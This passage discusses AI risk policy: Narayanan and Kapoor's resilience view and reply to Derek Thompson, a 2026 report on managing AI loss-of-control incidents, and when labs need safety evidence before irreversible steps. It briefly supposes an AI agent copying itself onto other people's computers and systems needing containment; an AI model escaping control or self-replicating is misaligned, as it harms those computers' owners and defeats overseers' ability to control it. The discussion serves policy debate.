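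Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help find out. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who can build AI. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify letting governments block dangerous releases. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that nuclear controls worked partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals could match a blocked model within months. They accept that government tests before release could still give defenders some time to prepare.

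Resilience also matters to people who take the worst case seriously. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends preparing now to contain a dangerous system and to live through the shutdown of critical infrastructure that containment might require.

A careful trial is a reasonable way for a lab to learn when it can undo a mistake, as OpenAI could by withdrawing an update. But a lab needs evidence of safety before it takes risks it can't undo, such as publishing a model's weights or running an agent that could copy itself onto other people's computers.
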